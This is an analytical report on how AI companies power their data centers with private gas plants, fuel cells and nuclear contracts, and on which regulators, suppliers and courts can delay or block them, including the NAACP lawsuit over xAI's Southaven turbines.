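Amazon powered all its data centers from the grid until 2026. Thomas (2026) reports in *Scoop* that GW Ranch is its first large off-grid project. The 7.65 gigawatts in the table are the plant's nameplate capacity, while its permit describes a delivered output of 5 gigawatts. Amazon bought the site, which gives it more control than a tenant has, but it still plans to buy the electricity from the plant. It has also held talks with the developers of a 4.5-gigawatt gas plant in Homer City, Pennsylvania.

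Google was the most reluctant of these companies to use on-site gas. By mid-2026 it had confirmed its partnership with Crusoe at Goodnight but had not publicly committed to buy the gas plant's output. In Wyoming, it plans to use 900 megawatts of Bloom fuel cells alongside more than a gigawatt of large turbines. Google is more directly involved in the Meitner Energy Center in the Texas Panhandle, which it launched with the energy developer Intersect. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center and Generation Complex in Texas Panhandle* (Patel, 2026) reports that the site will combine wind, solar, storage and gas.

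Thomas (2026), in *Data Center Developers Have Announced More Than 100 GW*, reports that Anthropic was an insignificant buyer of behind-the-meter gas power as late as June but has since become one of the largest. Besides the Texas campus, Anthropic has agreed to use 300 to 500 megawatts from Enchanted Rock (ERock), which makes small gas generators.

Anthropic may also be the customer for a project announced in December. EconoTimes' *Vistra, Diamondback and Helix Target 486 MW for West Texas AI Campus* (2026) describes a venture by a power producer, an oil company and an infrastructure firm to supply a "leading frontier AI lab" near Midland, Texas, from late 2027. *ERock Will Supply Generators for 486-MW Texas Data Center Campus* (Proctor, 2026) names ERock as the generator supplier for a campus of the same size. The supplier and capacity match those in Anthropic's deal, but the venture hasn't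 identified the lab.

### Power as a service

Like VoltaGrid, companies such as Williams and Solaris sell data centers electricity rather than equipment. Their contracts specify how much power they must provide and how reliably. If a pipeline is late, the companies can truck in compressed gas. Bloom and Enchanted Rock, which make their own equipment, increasingly sell electricity this way too.

AI companies have good reasons to leave the work to these specialists. A power plant needs a crew around the clock, and the service company takes on some of the risk of delays. Holbrook and colleagues note that the contracts usually penalize late delivery and outages more heavily than a utility's contract would. But if the customer has separate contracts for the building and the power and one is late, the customer can end up paying for the other while it sits idle.

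A service company such as VoltaGrid could switch off a data center faster than any chip supplier could affect it, but it would have strong reasons not to. At an off-grid site nobody else can buy the electricity, so VoltaGrid would lose its income from the plant and probably owe penalties. It could eventually move the engines to another customer, since many of them fit in containers and generators are scarce, but moving hundreds of them would take months. VoltaGrid still has a better alternative than Broadcom has with a chip that only OpenAI can use.

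AI companies have more leverage before construction starts, because a plant is hard to finance without a customer. Lenders want a long contract with a reliable buyer, but buyers want a credible schedule, which a developer can't offer until it has used the lenders' money to pay deposits on the equipment. A contract with Amazon or Microsoft can therefore decide whether a plant gets built. Fermi America, which plans a very large private power plant in Texas, got stuck at this stage. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* found in June that Fermi had no tenant and that satellite images showed no noticeable construction for months.

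### How much private gas power is real?

Published totals range from 3 to more than 115 gigawatts because they measure different things:

| Count | Date in 2026 | What it covers | Gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanview | Autumn | All announced American plants | More than 115 |
| Cleanview | Autumn | Plants under construction | 15.8 |
| Cleanview | Autumn | Plants in operation | 4.9 |
| SemiAnalysis | September | Binding equipment orders | 75 |
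| SemiAnalysis | September | American IT capacity running on such plants by year-end | About 3 |
| BloombergNEF | March | Plants planned worldwide | About 114 |

Cleanview's 4.9 gigawatts and SemiAnalysis's 3 gigawatts are consistent, because Cleanview counts generators while SemiAnalysis counts the computers they can support. Stargate Frontier plans 1.64 gigawatts of engines for each gigawatt of computers. At that ratio, 4.9 gigawatts of generators would support almost exactly 3 gigawatts of computers. The ratio varies between sites, so how closely the figures match is partly luck.

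Capacity has grown faster than Cleanview expected. In June, Cleanview counted 2 gigawatts in operation, three-quarters of it at xAI's sites, and forecast about 3 gigawatts by the end of the year.

The construction figure of 15.8 gigawatts needs more caution. Cleanview counted only 1.1 gigawatts of plants under construction in June, and Thomas wrote in October that the amount had roughly quadrupled, which would make it 4 to 5 gigawatts. The higher figure probably uses a broader definition. Cleanview's June total was 7.8 gigawatts when it included campuses where data center construction had begun but work on the power plant hadn't.

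SemiAnalysis's total of 75 gigawatts falls between Cleanview's other totals because companies order generators long before installing them. If the two firms are counting largely the same projects, subtracting the capacity already running or under construction leaves more than 50 gigawatts of equipment on order. An order is better evidence than a press release because the buyer has usually paid a deposit, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular site will be finished. Buyers whose projects fail can sell their place in the queue, and one place sold for 16 percent more than the turbine's contract price.

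Many of the announced plants will never be built. Cleanview's *How Many Gas Power Plants Is America Going To Build?* found that only 31 percent of the gas plants proposed between 2000 and 2023 reached operation. At that rate, the 115 gigawatts announced would yield about 36 gigawatts of generators, enough for about 22 gigawatts of computers at Stargate Frontier's ratio. The share could be higher for AI companies, which are richer and in more of a hurry than most earlier customers, but announcements have grown so quickly that more of them may be speculative. Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid* counted only 56 gigawatts in February, half the autumn total. Global Energy Monitor (2026) warns that it has become nearly impossible to guess which proposals have a real chance.

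### Five billion dollars per gigawatt

Holbrook and colleagues estimate that an off-grid plant costs about $5 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. This seems reasonable, though perhaps a little high for engines. At late-2025 engine prices of $1,700 to $2,000 per kilowatt, the 2.3 gigawatts of generation planned for Stargate Frontier would cost $3.9 to $4.6 billion, or around $3 billion per gigawatt of IT capacity. Prices have risen since then, and batteries and other electrical equipment add to the cost. With the same ratio of generation to IT capacity, fuel cells would cost $5 billion or more per gigawatt of IT capacity.

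They estimate that a gigawatt of computers serving models to paying customers can bring in $100 billion a year, with a gross margin above 90 percent. At that rate, a developer would earn back the price of the plant that powers them in 20 days.

That estimate assumes that all the computers serve customers. Anthropic spent less than a third of its computing bill on serving customers in the first half of 2026, so its average revenue per gigawatt would be closer to $30 billion, and the plant would pay for itself in about two months. A cloud company that only rents out the chips would earn $10 to $12 billion a year, so the plant would take five or six months to pay for itself. SemiAnalysis also sells research on these projects to the industry and has promoted its own early prediction that on-site gas would spread, so it has some interest in making the case for on-site gas look strong.

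A gigawatt of Nvidia racks costs about $35 billion at recent prices. If the chips stay useful for five years, leaving them idle for one year wastes about $7 billion, more than the plant costs. A developer that already has the chips should therefore be willing to pay for a plant that saves it a year of waiting, even if its revenue is only a fraction of what SemiAnalysis expects.

Suppliers and officials can put much more pressure on a developer by threatening to delay its private power plant than by making the plant more expensive. Doubling the plant's price would add $5 billion to a project that already spends seven times that on chips.

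### From private plant to grid

Most data centers are grid-supplied and run their generators only in an outage. A grid-parallel site can draw on its own plant and the grid at the same time. An export-only site runs on its own plant and can sell surplus electricity to the grid, but has no right to import any. An off-grid site can neither import nor export electricity. Companies use these terms loosely, and some call a site off-grid when it is only waiting for its grid connection.

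Many private plants power a data center only until it can connect to the grid. xAI used its turbines this way at Colossus 1. Crusoe intends to do the same for OpenAI in Abilene, and Amazon says GW Ranch is designed to move to the grid when a connection becomes available. The Midland project could get a connection of up to 800 megawatts as early as 2029.

Data center owners prefer the grid in the long run because its millions of customers share the cost of spare generators, while the owner of an isolated plant has to pay for all of them. The grid is also more reliable. Some off-grid projects expect only 99 percent availability, or almost 88 hours without power a year. Such outages are tolerable for training, which can resume from a saved copy of the model, but much less so for serving customers. Once the data center connects to the grid, the company can keep its gas generators as backup instead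 of buying diesel ones.

Connecting to the grid gives the utility some leverage over the data center, and how much depends on what the site can still generate itself. Holbrook and colleagues give three examples of grid-parallel sites with a 1,000-megawatt data center:

- With 250 megawatts of its own generation, the site needs 750 megawatts from the grid at full load. The utility could shut down most of it.
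- With 1,200 megawatts of generation and the right to import 250, it can do without the utility. It would lose three-quarters of its computing if its own plant stopped.
- With 1,200 megawatts of generation and the right to import 1,000, it can run entirely on either source.

A data center with both a gas plant and a grid connection is harder to shut down than an off-grid one, because someone would have to cut off both sources of power. An off-grid data center doesn't rely on the utility, but it depends completely on one plant and its fuel. Connecting to the grid after starting on gas can therefore make an AI company more independent, if it keeps enough generators to run the whole site and is allowed to use them. A company that rents its turbines may be tempted to return them once grid power arrives.

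Data centers may also rely on temporary gas plants for longer than planned. Holbrook and colleagues expect the American grid to run out of spare capacity in 2028, and a BloombergNEF analyst quoted by MIT Technology Review warns that new gas plants could stay in use long after their intended end date.

Data centers that use existing power plants are less independent of the grid, because the grid already relies on those plants. In May 2026, Texas regulators approved a plan for a 760-megawatt data center to use a 1,099-megawatt gas plant in Freestone County. Under the two arrangements of this kind that Texas had approved by then, the grid operator can call for the plant's entire output, giving the data center 30 minutes to reduce its consumption or switch to backup power.

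## Who can still stop a private gas plant

No utility can disconnect an off-grid data center, but its owner still needs an air permit, a gas pipeline, generators, spare parts, and people to install and repair the equipment. Air permits have caused the most conflict so far, partly because the public can object to them.

### When a plant needs an air permit

American air permits depend on a plant's potential to emit, which is the amount of each pollutant it would release if it ran at full power all year. For gas plants, the pollutants that matter most are carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides (NOx), a main cause of smog. The federal Clean Air Act and its rules set the main thresholds, and state or local agencies usually issue the permits:

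| Potential to emit, per pollutant | What the plant needs | What this involves |
|---|---|---|
| Below the major-source threshold | A minor-source construction permit | At least 30 days of public comment |
| 250 tons a year or more | A major-source review before construction | The best available pollution controls, air modeling and public comment |
| 100 tons a year or more | An operating permit as well, renewed every five years | Monitoring and reporting; the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can object |

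The major-source threshold drops to 100 tons for combined-cycle plants, because the EPA classes them with steam power plants. It can be as low as 10 tons in places that don't meet the federal ozone standard. In Dallas and Houston it is 25 tons, and a developer there must also pay other polluters to cut emissions by more than the new plant will add.

Holbrook and colleagues calculate that a plant with pollution controls, emitting 0.10 grams of NOx per kilowatt-hour, would reach the 250-ton threshold for major-source review at about 259 megawatts. A one-gigawatt plant would emit almost four times that much. Its developer can choose cleaner equipment, accept a legally binding cap on emissions or operating hours, or go through the review, which may add years. Regulators call a capped plant a synthetic minor source. The cap gives them lasting leverage over the plant, because raising it later triggers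 the full review as if the plant were new.

### How developers choose a state

States add their own rules below the federal thresholds. Virginia requires a permit for any source that emits more than 40 tons of NOx a year, and some California districts require pollution controls at 10 pounds a day (less than 2 tons a year). Texas requires controls on every new plant but offers standard permits for common designs. It approved a 560-megawatt fuel cell plant 26 days after receiving the application and charged a $900 fee.

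Developers can weaken a strict state's leverage by building elsewhere, and xAI did this by putting a power plant just across a state line. Its Colossus 2 data center is in Memphis, Tennessee, a few hundred meters from the Mississippi border. In July 2025 an xAI affiliate bought a former Duke Energy site in Southaven, Mississippi, and put the power plant there. Shelby County, Tennessee, had issued the permit for the turbines at Colossus 1, but Mississippi decided on the air permit for the Southaven plant, even though people in Tennessee breathe its emissions.

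Moving to another state doesn't exempt a plant from the Clean Air Act. Citizens can sue to enforce the Act in federal court, and xAI's opponents have done so.

### xAI's turbines in Southaven

Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI in July 2025 that it could run turbines in Southaven without an air permit as long as they were "mobile" and "temporary", meaning that they sat on trailers and each would stay for less than 12 months. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that xAI started with 18 turbines in August and kept adding more without telling the agency first. In May 2026, when there were 46, the agency said xAI didn't have to notify it, and by July there were 69.

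The company also applied for a permit for a permanent plant. Mississippi's Permit Board unanimously approved the permit in March 2026, allowing 41 turbines with about 1.2 gigawatts of capacity. The civil rights organization NAACP and two other groups appealed it on April 9, according to the NAACP (2026).

Five days later the NAACP sued xAI over 27 temporary turbines that the company installed between August and December 2025. The NAACP's *Complaint* (2026) estimates that they could emit over 1,700 tons of NOx a year, almost seven times the major-source threshold. The turbines can generate at least 495 megawatts, so they would emit about 0.36 grams per kilowatt-hour, more than three times the rate that Holbrook and colleagues use for a plant with pollution controls.

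The NAACP wants the court to shut down the turbines until xAI has permits and pollution controls for them. It also wants penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation (Stan, 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). A single violation lasting a year would cost xAI at most about $45 million. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be about $1.2 billion a year.

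Even that might not have persuaded xAI to wait for a permit. At Stargate Frontier's ratio of generators to computers, 495 megawatts of turbines could run about 300 megawatts of computers. A cloud company could rent out those computers for more than $3 billion a year. An order to shut down the turbines would therefore be a much stronger threat than the fines.

### Can a turbine on a trailer be stationary?

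Federal rules exempt portable "nonroad engines" that stay on a site for less than 12 months from the permits that stationary plants need. In April 2026, Green Building Law Update's *Why xAI Is Likely to Prevail in NAACP Data Center Lawsuit* defended xAI's position on similar grounds, describing the turbines as mobile units that would supply power until a grid connection was ready.

The NAACP argues that the exemption doesn't cover turbines of this size. A separate federal emission standard applies to stationary turbines that burn at least 10 million British thermal units of fuel an hour, enough to generate roughly one megawatt. The turbines in Southaven average about 18 megawatts. The NAACP says that under the Clean Air Act, any machine subject to such a standard is a stationary source and can't be a nonroad engine.

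xAI's trailers don't change this, because the standard allows a stationary turbine to "be mounted on a vehicle for portability". Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits* points out that the EPA repeated this in January 2026, before the NAACP sued. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about as long as two semi-trailers. If the NAACP is right, the 12-month limit is irrelevant, because xAI needed a permit from the first day.

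On October 30, Judge Debra Brown rejected xAI's motion to dismiss the case. She ruled that the turbines are not exempt as mobile sources. She accepted that Mississippi's agency had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, but said the court didn't have to follow that view. She also rejected xAI's argument that lawsuits by citizen groups under the Clean Air Act are unconstitutional. The ruling doesn't decide the whole case, but it leaves xAI without its main defense.

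### The government's attempt to end the case

In June, the Justice Department asked to join the case and asked the court to dismiss it. A Pentagon official told the court that xAI's model, Grok, "provides critical support" for the military and had helped in attacks on Iran, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). Mississippi's governor also warned that stopping the turbines would endanger national security.

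In October Brown let the department join the case but not end it. *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (Lin, 2026) quotes Brown's finding that Congress meant to let citizens sue even when governments "decline to enforce the Clean Air Act". If the department had won, a federal government that favored an AI project could have protected it from citizen lawsuits.

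The department is still trying to end the lawsuit. *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026) reports that it filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the department can end the case. It had also asked a federal appeals court to pause the case. *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that xAI supported that request by arguing that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

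Meanwhile, the turbines have kept running. The court postponed an August 24 hearing on the NAACP's request to shut them down, according to the investment platform Webull. In late November, Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, still listed no decision on the request on its case page, *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*.

xAI has agreed with Mississippi's agency to retire the 69 turbines in stages, starting in August 2026 and ending on July 14, 2027. The agency let 13 of them run past the 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months, even though the limit was a condition of the exemption. xAI had asked for more time because supply problems had delayed the permanent turbines.

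xAI will probably have removed the turbines by July 2027, so unless the court orders a shutdown before then, the case will mostly be about penalties. The case also doesn't challenge the permanent plant. The appeal against that plant's permit could do more to limit xAI's power supply in the long run.

### How Project Jupiter lost its turbines

Permit objections have had much more effect on Project Jupiter, OpenAI's planned campus in New Mexico. In November 2025, its developer applied for permits for two separate gas plants, each designed to stay just below the 250-ton threshold. One could have emitted 521 tons of NOx a year at full power, and the developer proposed to cap it at 248.9 tons.

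New Mexico's Environment Department decided it couldn't enforce a cap so close to the threshold. The developer lowered both caps to 245 tons, and the department announced it intended to issue the permits. After 7,155 public comments arrived, the department's head agreed to a hearing. In April 2026 the developer withdrew both applications and replaced the turbines with fuel cells.

The new design would emit about 37 tons of NOx a year, roughly 92 percent less than the two caps combined. The dispute continued, and New Mexico's Supreme Court suspended the permit proceedings on August 23. On September 1 it unanimously refused to let them resume, even temporarily. The developer couldn't get a permit while the suspension lasted, though the court hadn't decided whether the project should get one.

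Nebius, a cloud company building a data center in New Jersey for Microsoft, also gave up its original plan. Holbrook and colleagues report that permit delays led it to switch to fuel cells. Under a ten-year agreement, 328 megawatts of Bloom fuel cells will replace the planned generators. Nebius presented the change as a faster route with fewer permit requirements.

### Fuel cells still need gas

Fuel cells ease the permit problem because they emit little NOx. At the rate expected for Project Jupiter, a developer could build about 16 gigawatts of them before reaching 250 tons of NOx. A fuel cell plant still needs a permit, which opponents can challenge. The city of Hilliard, Ohio, appealed the air permit for a 73-megawatt fuel cell plant at an Amazon data center, even though the plant's emissions were below the thresholds for a major-source review.

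Switching to fuel cells also makes a developer more dependent on one manufacturer. Bloom has 3.8 gigawatts of the data center orders that SemiAnalysis tracks, while FuelCell Energy, its nearest competitor, has 0.03. A developer that wants to avoid a long permit dispute therefore has almost no other supplier to turn to if Bloom raises its price or delivers late.

Fuel cells also run on natural gas, so Project Jupiter still needs its pipeline. The pipeline company Transwestern was due to start deliveries on August 15, 2026, but it had no approved route by then. It now aims for February 1, 2027. To meet that date, it would have needed approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) by about November, faster than any comparable project on record. Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May, at least eight months after the original date, and full supply in mid-2028.

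An eight-month delay to 1.3 gigawatts of computers could postpone around $9 billion of revenue at cloud rental prices. The actual figure should be smaller, because the campus would have opened in stages. It's also unclear how much of the delay comes from the pipeline, since the campus couldn't use the gas without an air permit for its fuel cells.

### Who can block a pipeline

Developers can avoid FERC by building a pipeline entirely within Texas. The main authority is then the state's Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas. The line may still need federal permits to cross water. Crusoe applied for its own gas line to the plant in Abilene. Another Texas developer has budgeted $120 million for a 31-mile extension, which is small compared with the cost of a plant that supplies one gigawatt of computers, about $5 billion.

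The owner of a private pipeline can't force anyone to sell a right of way, so one landowner who refuses can make the developer choose another route. Rerouting could take time, but a landowner can't easily stop the project unless every alternative route crosses the same property.

Federal approval slows even short pipelines. A 13-mile pipeline in Louisiana, which will supply the utility plants that power Meta's Hyperion campus, should take 19 months from application to first delivery.

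A finished pipeline doesn't guarantee enough gas. Under a firm contract, the pipeline company must deliver up to an agreed amount each day, but it can cut off customers with interruptible service when the line is full. The planned Nexus Hubbard campus in Texas has a firm contract for enough gas to run about 750 megawatts of engines, but it has applied for an air permit for 5,230 megawatts. Running all of those engines would take about seven times as much gas, and without more firm contracts, most of them would have no guaranteed supply. A gas supplier therefore has some control over how far a campus can expand, even after the first engines are running.

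### Turbine and engine makers

Generator makers are more likely to delay a plant than to refuse to supply it. Data center developers placed about 20 gigawatts of binding orders in the second quarter of 2026, over 25% of all orders SemiAnalysis tracks. INNIO, which makes the Jenbacher engines that OpenAI's Stargate Frontier campus will use, could produce only 3.5 gigawatts in all of 2025.

A customer that can't wait until after 2030 for a large turbine can buy someone else's place in the queue and get delivery within about two years. One buyer paid a 16 percent premium for a place and, with all costs included, spent 46 percent more than the contract price. Some sellers are speculators who ordered turbines without a data center to put them in. Their orders lengthen the queue, but they also let a rich developer get turbines even when the manufacturer won't supply it soon.

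Engines are easier to get, and the supply is growing. INNIO expects to make around 10 gigawatts a year by 2030, and Caterpillar is raising its output of large engines to nearly three times the 2024 level. Newer suppliers, including Enchanted Rock and FTAI Power, are also expanding quickly.

Now that 22 generator manufacturers have large data center orders, one manufacturer's refusal to sell is unlikely to stop a plant. The customer would need a new design and probably an amended permit, but it could buy from several other manufacturers. Generators are therefore much less of a chokepoint than advanced chips, for which TSMC has no close substitute.

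The newer suppliers don't help much with transformers and medium-voltage switchgear, which every plant needs. Both are in short supply, partly because data centers also use them to distribute power on site. Holbrook and colleagues think these parts increasingly limit how fast plants can open.

Delays can also affect the best-funded buyers. The late delivery of xAI's permanent turbines has so far disrupted its plans for Southaven more visibly than the NAACP's lawsuit has.

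### Spare parts and service

A manufacturer loses most, but not all, of its leverage when it delivers a generator. An engine that runs 8,000 hours a year needs regular smaller services and a major overhaul after seven and a half to ten years. The owner of a common engine can probably hire another company for much of this work, but the owner of an unusual machine may have to rely on its manufacturer.

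Bloom's customers are the most exposed. Bloom does most of the installation and maintenance itself and trains its own staff. Because its fuel cells last only five or six years, Nebius will probably need a full set of replacements before its ten-year agreement ends. If Bloom stopped supplying them, the plant would gradually lose output rather than shut down at once.

Even so, Holbrook and colleagues find that a manufacturer's willingness to install and service its own equipment increasingly helps it win orders.

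### Skilled labor

Construction workers are scarce too. SemiAnalysis estimates that American data center projects will be 288,000 workers short in 2027. Electricians do about 30 percent of the work on a site, and their share may approach 40 percent by 2030.

The choice of generator determines which workers a project needs. A combined-cycle plant needs boilermakers, who build and repair high-pressure steam equipment. The United States has only 10,200 of them, and the government expects the number to fall. Engines need electricians but not boilermakers, so a plant that uses engines competes for electricians with the data center it will supply. Fuel cells need none of the scarcest trades.

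Developers can also assemble electrical and mechanical equipment in a factory, which cuts labor on the site by about 63 percent and licensed electricians' hours there by about 85 percent.

The shortage slows projects, but it gives nobody much control over them. A worker who turns down a job in Abilene only slightly delays that project or raises its cost. Many workers would have to refuse together to put real pressure on an AI company, and no such refusal caused the delays at Southaven, Project Jupiter or Nebius.

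### Do outsiders stop plants or only delay them?

None of these three projects has been abandoned. Nebius changed its equipment, xAI kept generating, and Project Jupiter is late but still has a customer that has committed a great deal of money. Each month of delay adds costs and gives lenders and tenants a reason to leave, so an objection that only delays OpenAI could end a project whose developer has less money. Most proposed American gas plants never open, usually with less publicity than a lawsuit against Elon Musk receives.

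Opponents have the most leverage before a plant starts running. At Project Jupiter, the developer had to wait for permission, so every comment, hearing and court order delayed it. xAI's turbines were already running when the NAACP sued, so delays in court helped xAI. By then, the company could also argue that the military depended on the computers the turbines powered. A developer with a sympathetic regulator therefore has a strong incentive to start running a plant before objections are resolved, although Brown's ruling makes that riskier for the next company.

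Regulators keep some power over a finished plant through emission caps and operating permits, but preventing an expansion will probably be easier for them than closing a running plant. Pipeline builders, generator makers and construction workers lose most of their leverage once their work is done, while gas suppliers keep theirs because the plant needs fuel every day.

The largest AI companies can also shift work between campuses. OpenAI can operate without Project Jupiter because it has computers in Abilene and elsewhere. Anyone trying to slow the company's next model by blocking private gas plants would have to delay several at once, with different regulators and suppliers.

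## Nuclear power bought by AI companies

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta have signed contracts for several gigawatts of nuclear power, but none of them owns a reactor. In almost every deal, an energy company owns the plant and holds its license, and the electricity travels over the public grid. Most of the power comes from reactors that were already running. The rest would come from closed plants that their owners are reopening and from reactors with new designs.

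| Buyer and plant | Megawatts for the buyer | Owner and license holder | Planned delivery | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna, Pennsylvania | Up to 1,920 | Talen, with a cooperative as minority owner | Full amount by 2032 | Public grid |
| Amazon, Comanche Peak, Texas | Up to 1,200 | Vistra | Late 2027, full amount by 2032 | Direct, if Texas approves |
| Meta, Perry and Davis-Besse, Ohio | 2,176 | Vistra | December 2026 and December 2027 | Public grid |
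| Microsoft, Crane, Pennsylvania | 835 | Constellation | 2027 | Public grid |
| Google, Duane Arnold, Iowa | Most of about 615 | NextEra | Early 2029 | Public grid |
| Google, Hermes 2, Tennessee | 50 | Kairos | 2030 | Public grid |
| Amazon, Cascade, Washington | 320 at first | Energy Northwest | 2030s | Public grid |

### Buying from running reactors

Talen's Susquehanna plant has two reactors that together produce about 2,500 megawatts. In 2024 Amazon paid Talen $650 million for a data center campus next to the plant and planned to take up to 960 megawatts directly from it. Federal regulators blocked part of that plan, so in June 2025 the companies signed a larger contract that runs to 2042 and delivers power over the grid. Amazon can use the power at the campus or elsewhere in Pennsylvania.

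Amazon's 20-year contract covers half of the 2,400-megawatt Comanche Peak plant, with options for up to 20 more years. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* reports that Amazon will put a data center at the site. As of August 2026, the first delivery was still due in 2027, according to *Vistra supports Texas data center pause, execs say* (DiGangi, 2026). In October, Amazon added a 20-year agreement with Constellation's 1,790-megawatt Calvert Cliffs plant. *Amazon, Constellation sign 20-year PPA to expand Maryland nuclear plant* (Mirza, 2026) describes the agreement as support for upgrades and renovations at the plant.

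Meta has bought the most from existing plants. Besides the two Ohio plants in the table, it has a contract for Constellation's 1,121-megawatt Clinton plant in Illinois, starting in 2027.

These purchases add very little electricity. Vistra's chief executive, Jim Burke, told investors that the plants Meta is paying for "will continue to operate as they do today", feeding the grid for all customers. PJM, which operates that grid across 13 eastern states, is already short of power plants. *US Grid Constraints* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues, 2026) reports that PJM's auction for 2027 and 2028 secured a reserve of 14.4 percent, against a target of 20 percent. Supplying Meta's data centers will still require new plants. Meta mainly gets a predictable price and a claim to carbon-free power, and Vistra gets enough revenue to apply for 20 more years of operation.

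Uprates do add supply by raising a reactor's maximum output, usually through new turbines and other equipment. Meta's contracts include 433 megawatts of uprates at three Vistra plants, with the first due in 2031 and the last in 2034. The federal government intends to lend Vistra $4.2 billion for this work and for keeping about 4 gigawatts of existing capacity open (DiGangi, 2026, *DOE intends to loan Vistra $4.2B for nuclear fleet improvements*).

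Google has a similar agreement with Constellation. Canary Media's *Constellation and Google go in on nuclear uprates* puts the deal at $4.3 billion for 890 megawatts. If $4.3 billion is the cost of the uprates, they cost about $4,800 per kilowatt, more than twice the late-2025 price per kilowatt of a gas engine, though the uprated reactor will be much cheaper to fuel.

### Reopening closed plants

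Three closed American nuclear plants are preparing to restart, which Associated Press' *US is reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing electricity demand* (2026) calls unprecedented. Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* puts their combined capacity at 2.25 gigawatts. Microsoft is buying power from Crane, and Google is buying it from Duane Arnold. The third plant, Palisades in Michigan, has contracts with electricity cooperatives.

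Crane is the former Three Mile Island Unit 1, which closed in 2019 and was not the reactor involved in the 1979 accident. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy Crane's output for 20 years. Constellation says the restart is ahead of schedule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finished its environmental review in September 2026, but Constellation still needed an exemption and three license amendments from the NRC, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart* (2026).

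The plant also needed enough grid connection capacity. In June FERC, the federal energy regulator, let Constellation transfer 760 megawatts of connection rights to Crane from a plant in Philadelphia, as World Nuclear News' *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project* (2026) reports. A company without another plant in the region would have had no rights to transfer.

Even with the NRC's approval, Crane could run only until April 2034, when its previous license would have expired. Microsoft's 20-year contract should last until about 2047, so about 13 of those years depend on an extension that Constellation has said it will seek. This would be the license's second renewal, extending it from 60 years to 80. Most American reactors' licenses have been renewed once, but only a minority have been renewed twice, and Microsoft can't do much to secure a second renewal for Crane.

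The Duane Arnold nuclear plant closed in 2020. NextEra owned 70 percent of it and arranged to buy the rest from two cooperatives. Google will buy most of the plant's output for 25 years, and one of the cooperatives will buy the remainder.

Larson (2026), in *Nuclear Plant Restarts Show What Government Can Do With a Clear Mandate*, finds that the federal government took the same approach to all three restarts. For Crane, it provided a $1 billion loan as well as the license reviews. AI companies can't get power from many more restarts, because owners have already dismantled most other closed American reactors too far to reopen them.

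### Backing new designs

Google and Amazon are also supporting small reactors that developers could build partly in factories. Google is backing Kairos, which cools its reactor with molten salt, and Amazon is backing X-energy, which uses helium. Neither developer has a commercial reactor in operation.

Google agreed in 2024 to support up to 500 megawatts of Kairos reactors by 2035. The first, Hermes 2, will produce 50 megawatts in Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, will buy the electricity, and Google will receive the clean-energy credits.

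Amazon invested in X-energy in 2024 and wants to support more than 5 gigawatts of X-energy reactors by 2039. The Cascade project in Washington state would start with four reactors and could grow to twelve, or 960 megawatts. In October 2026, Amazon and X-energy signed an agreement with the utility AEP for another 960 megawatts in Indiana. AEP has not committed to building the plant. If the project goes ahead, Amazon would buy the power under a long-term contract that covers the cost of building and running the plant, according to *AEP signs 960-MW Indiana nuclear pact with Amazon, X-energy* (Walton, 2026).

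That condition matters because the last large American nuclear project, Vogtle in Georgia, opened seven years late and cost more than $30 billion. Utilities are reluctant to take that risk again. Under a contract that covers the plant's costs, Amazon would bear much of the risk without owning the reactors.

Meta has made deals with TerraPower and Oklo, whose reactors would also supply the public grid, according to Dallas Innovates' *Meta Strikes Deal With Irving's Vistra to Purchase Nuclear Power*. In September 2026, the engineering company Bechtel withdrew from one of TerraPower's projects.

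### Is anyone buying the power company?

The main exception is Alphabet, Google's parent, which agreed in December 2025 to buy the energy developer Intersect for $4.75 billion in cash plus debt. The purchase covered Intersect's staff and several gigawatts of power and data center projects in development or under construction. Intersect's other investors kept its operating plants in Texas and its California business. Intersect expected to have 10.8 gigawatts operating or in development by 2028.

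Intersect's projects use solar, wind, batteries and gas, as at the Meitner site, and it has no reactors. Unlike a power contract, the purchase lets Google decide which plants Intersect builds first, without competing with other customers for Intersect's attention. Intersect still has to buy turbines and get permits like any other developer.

Amazon has a stake in X-energy, which designs reactors but would not own the ones in Washington. Buying an existing reactor would be harder than buying a company like Intersect, because the NRC must approve any license transfer and the new owner would take on the staff, insurance and eventual cost of dismantling the plant.

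A contract for nuclear power delivered over the public grid doesn't reduce the local utility's leverage over a data center, and owning the reactor would add little independence. If Susquehanna shut down, Amazon's computers would keep running on electricity from other plants, and Amazon would have to replace the contracted power at market prices. If the local utility disconnected the data center, Amazon couldn't use Susquehanna's power there, regardless of its contract terms.

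### Connecting directly to a power plant

In a co-location arrangement, a data center draws power from the plant's side of the grid connection. The plant supplies the data center first and sells the rest. This can save years of waiting for new transmission lines, but it takes electricity away from customers who relied on that plant.

Amazon and Talen wanted to increase the power that Amazon's data center campus could take directly from the Susquehanna nuclear plant, from 300 to 480 megawatts. Two utilities, Exelon and AEP, objected that other customers might have to pay up to $140 million more a year for the grid. In November 2024 FERC, which regulates most American wholesale power markets, rejected the change by two votes to one. It said that PJM, the grid operator that had submitted the agreement, hadn't justified the agreement's special terms.

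Because of the ruling, Amazon agreed to receive the power through the grid and pay for using it, but the 2025 contract still doubled the planned supply. AEP, which had opposed the earlier arrangement, is now Amazon's partner in Indiana.

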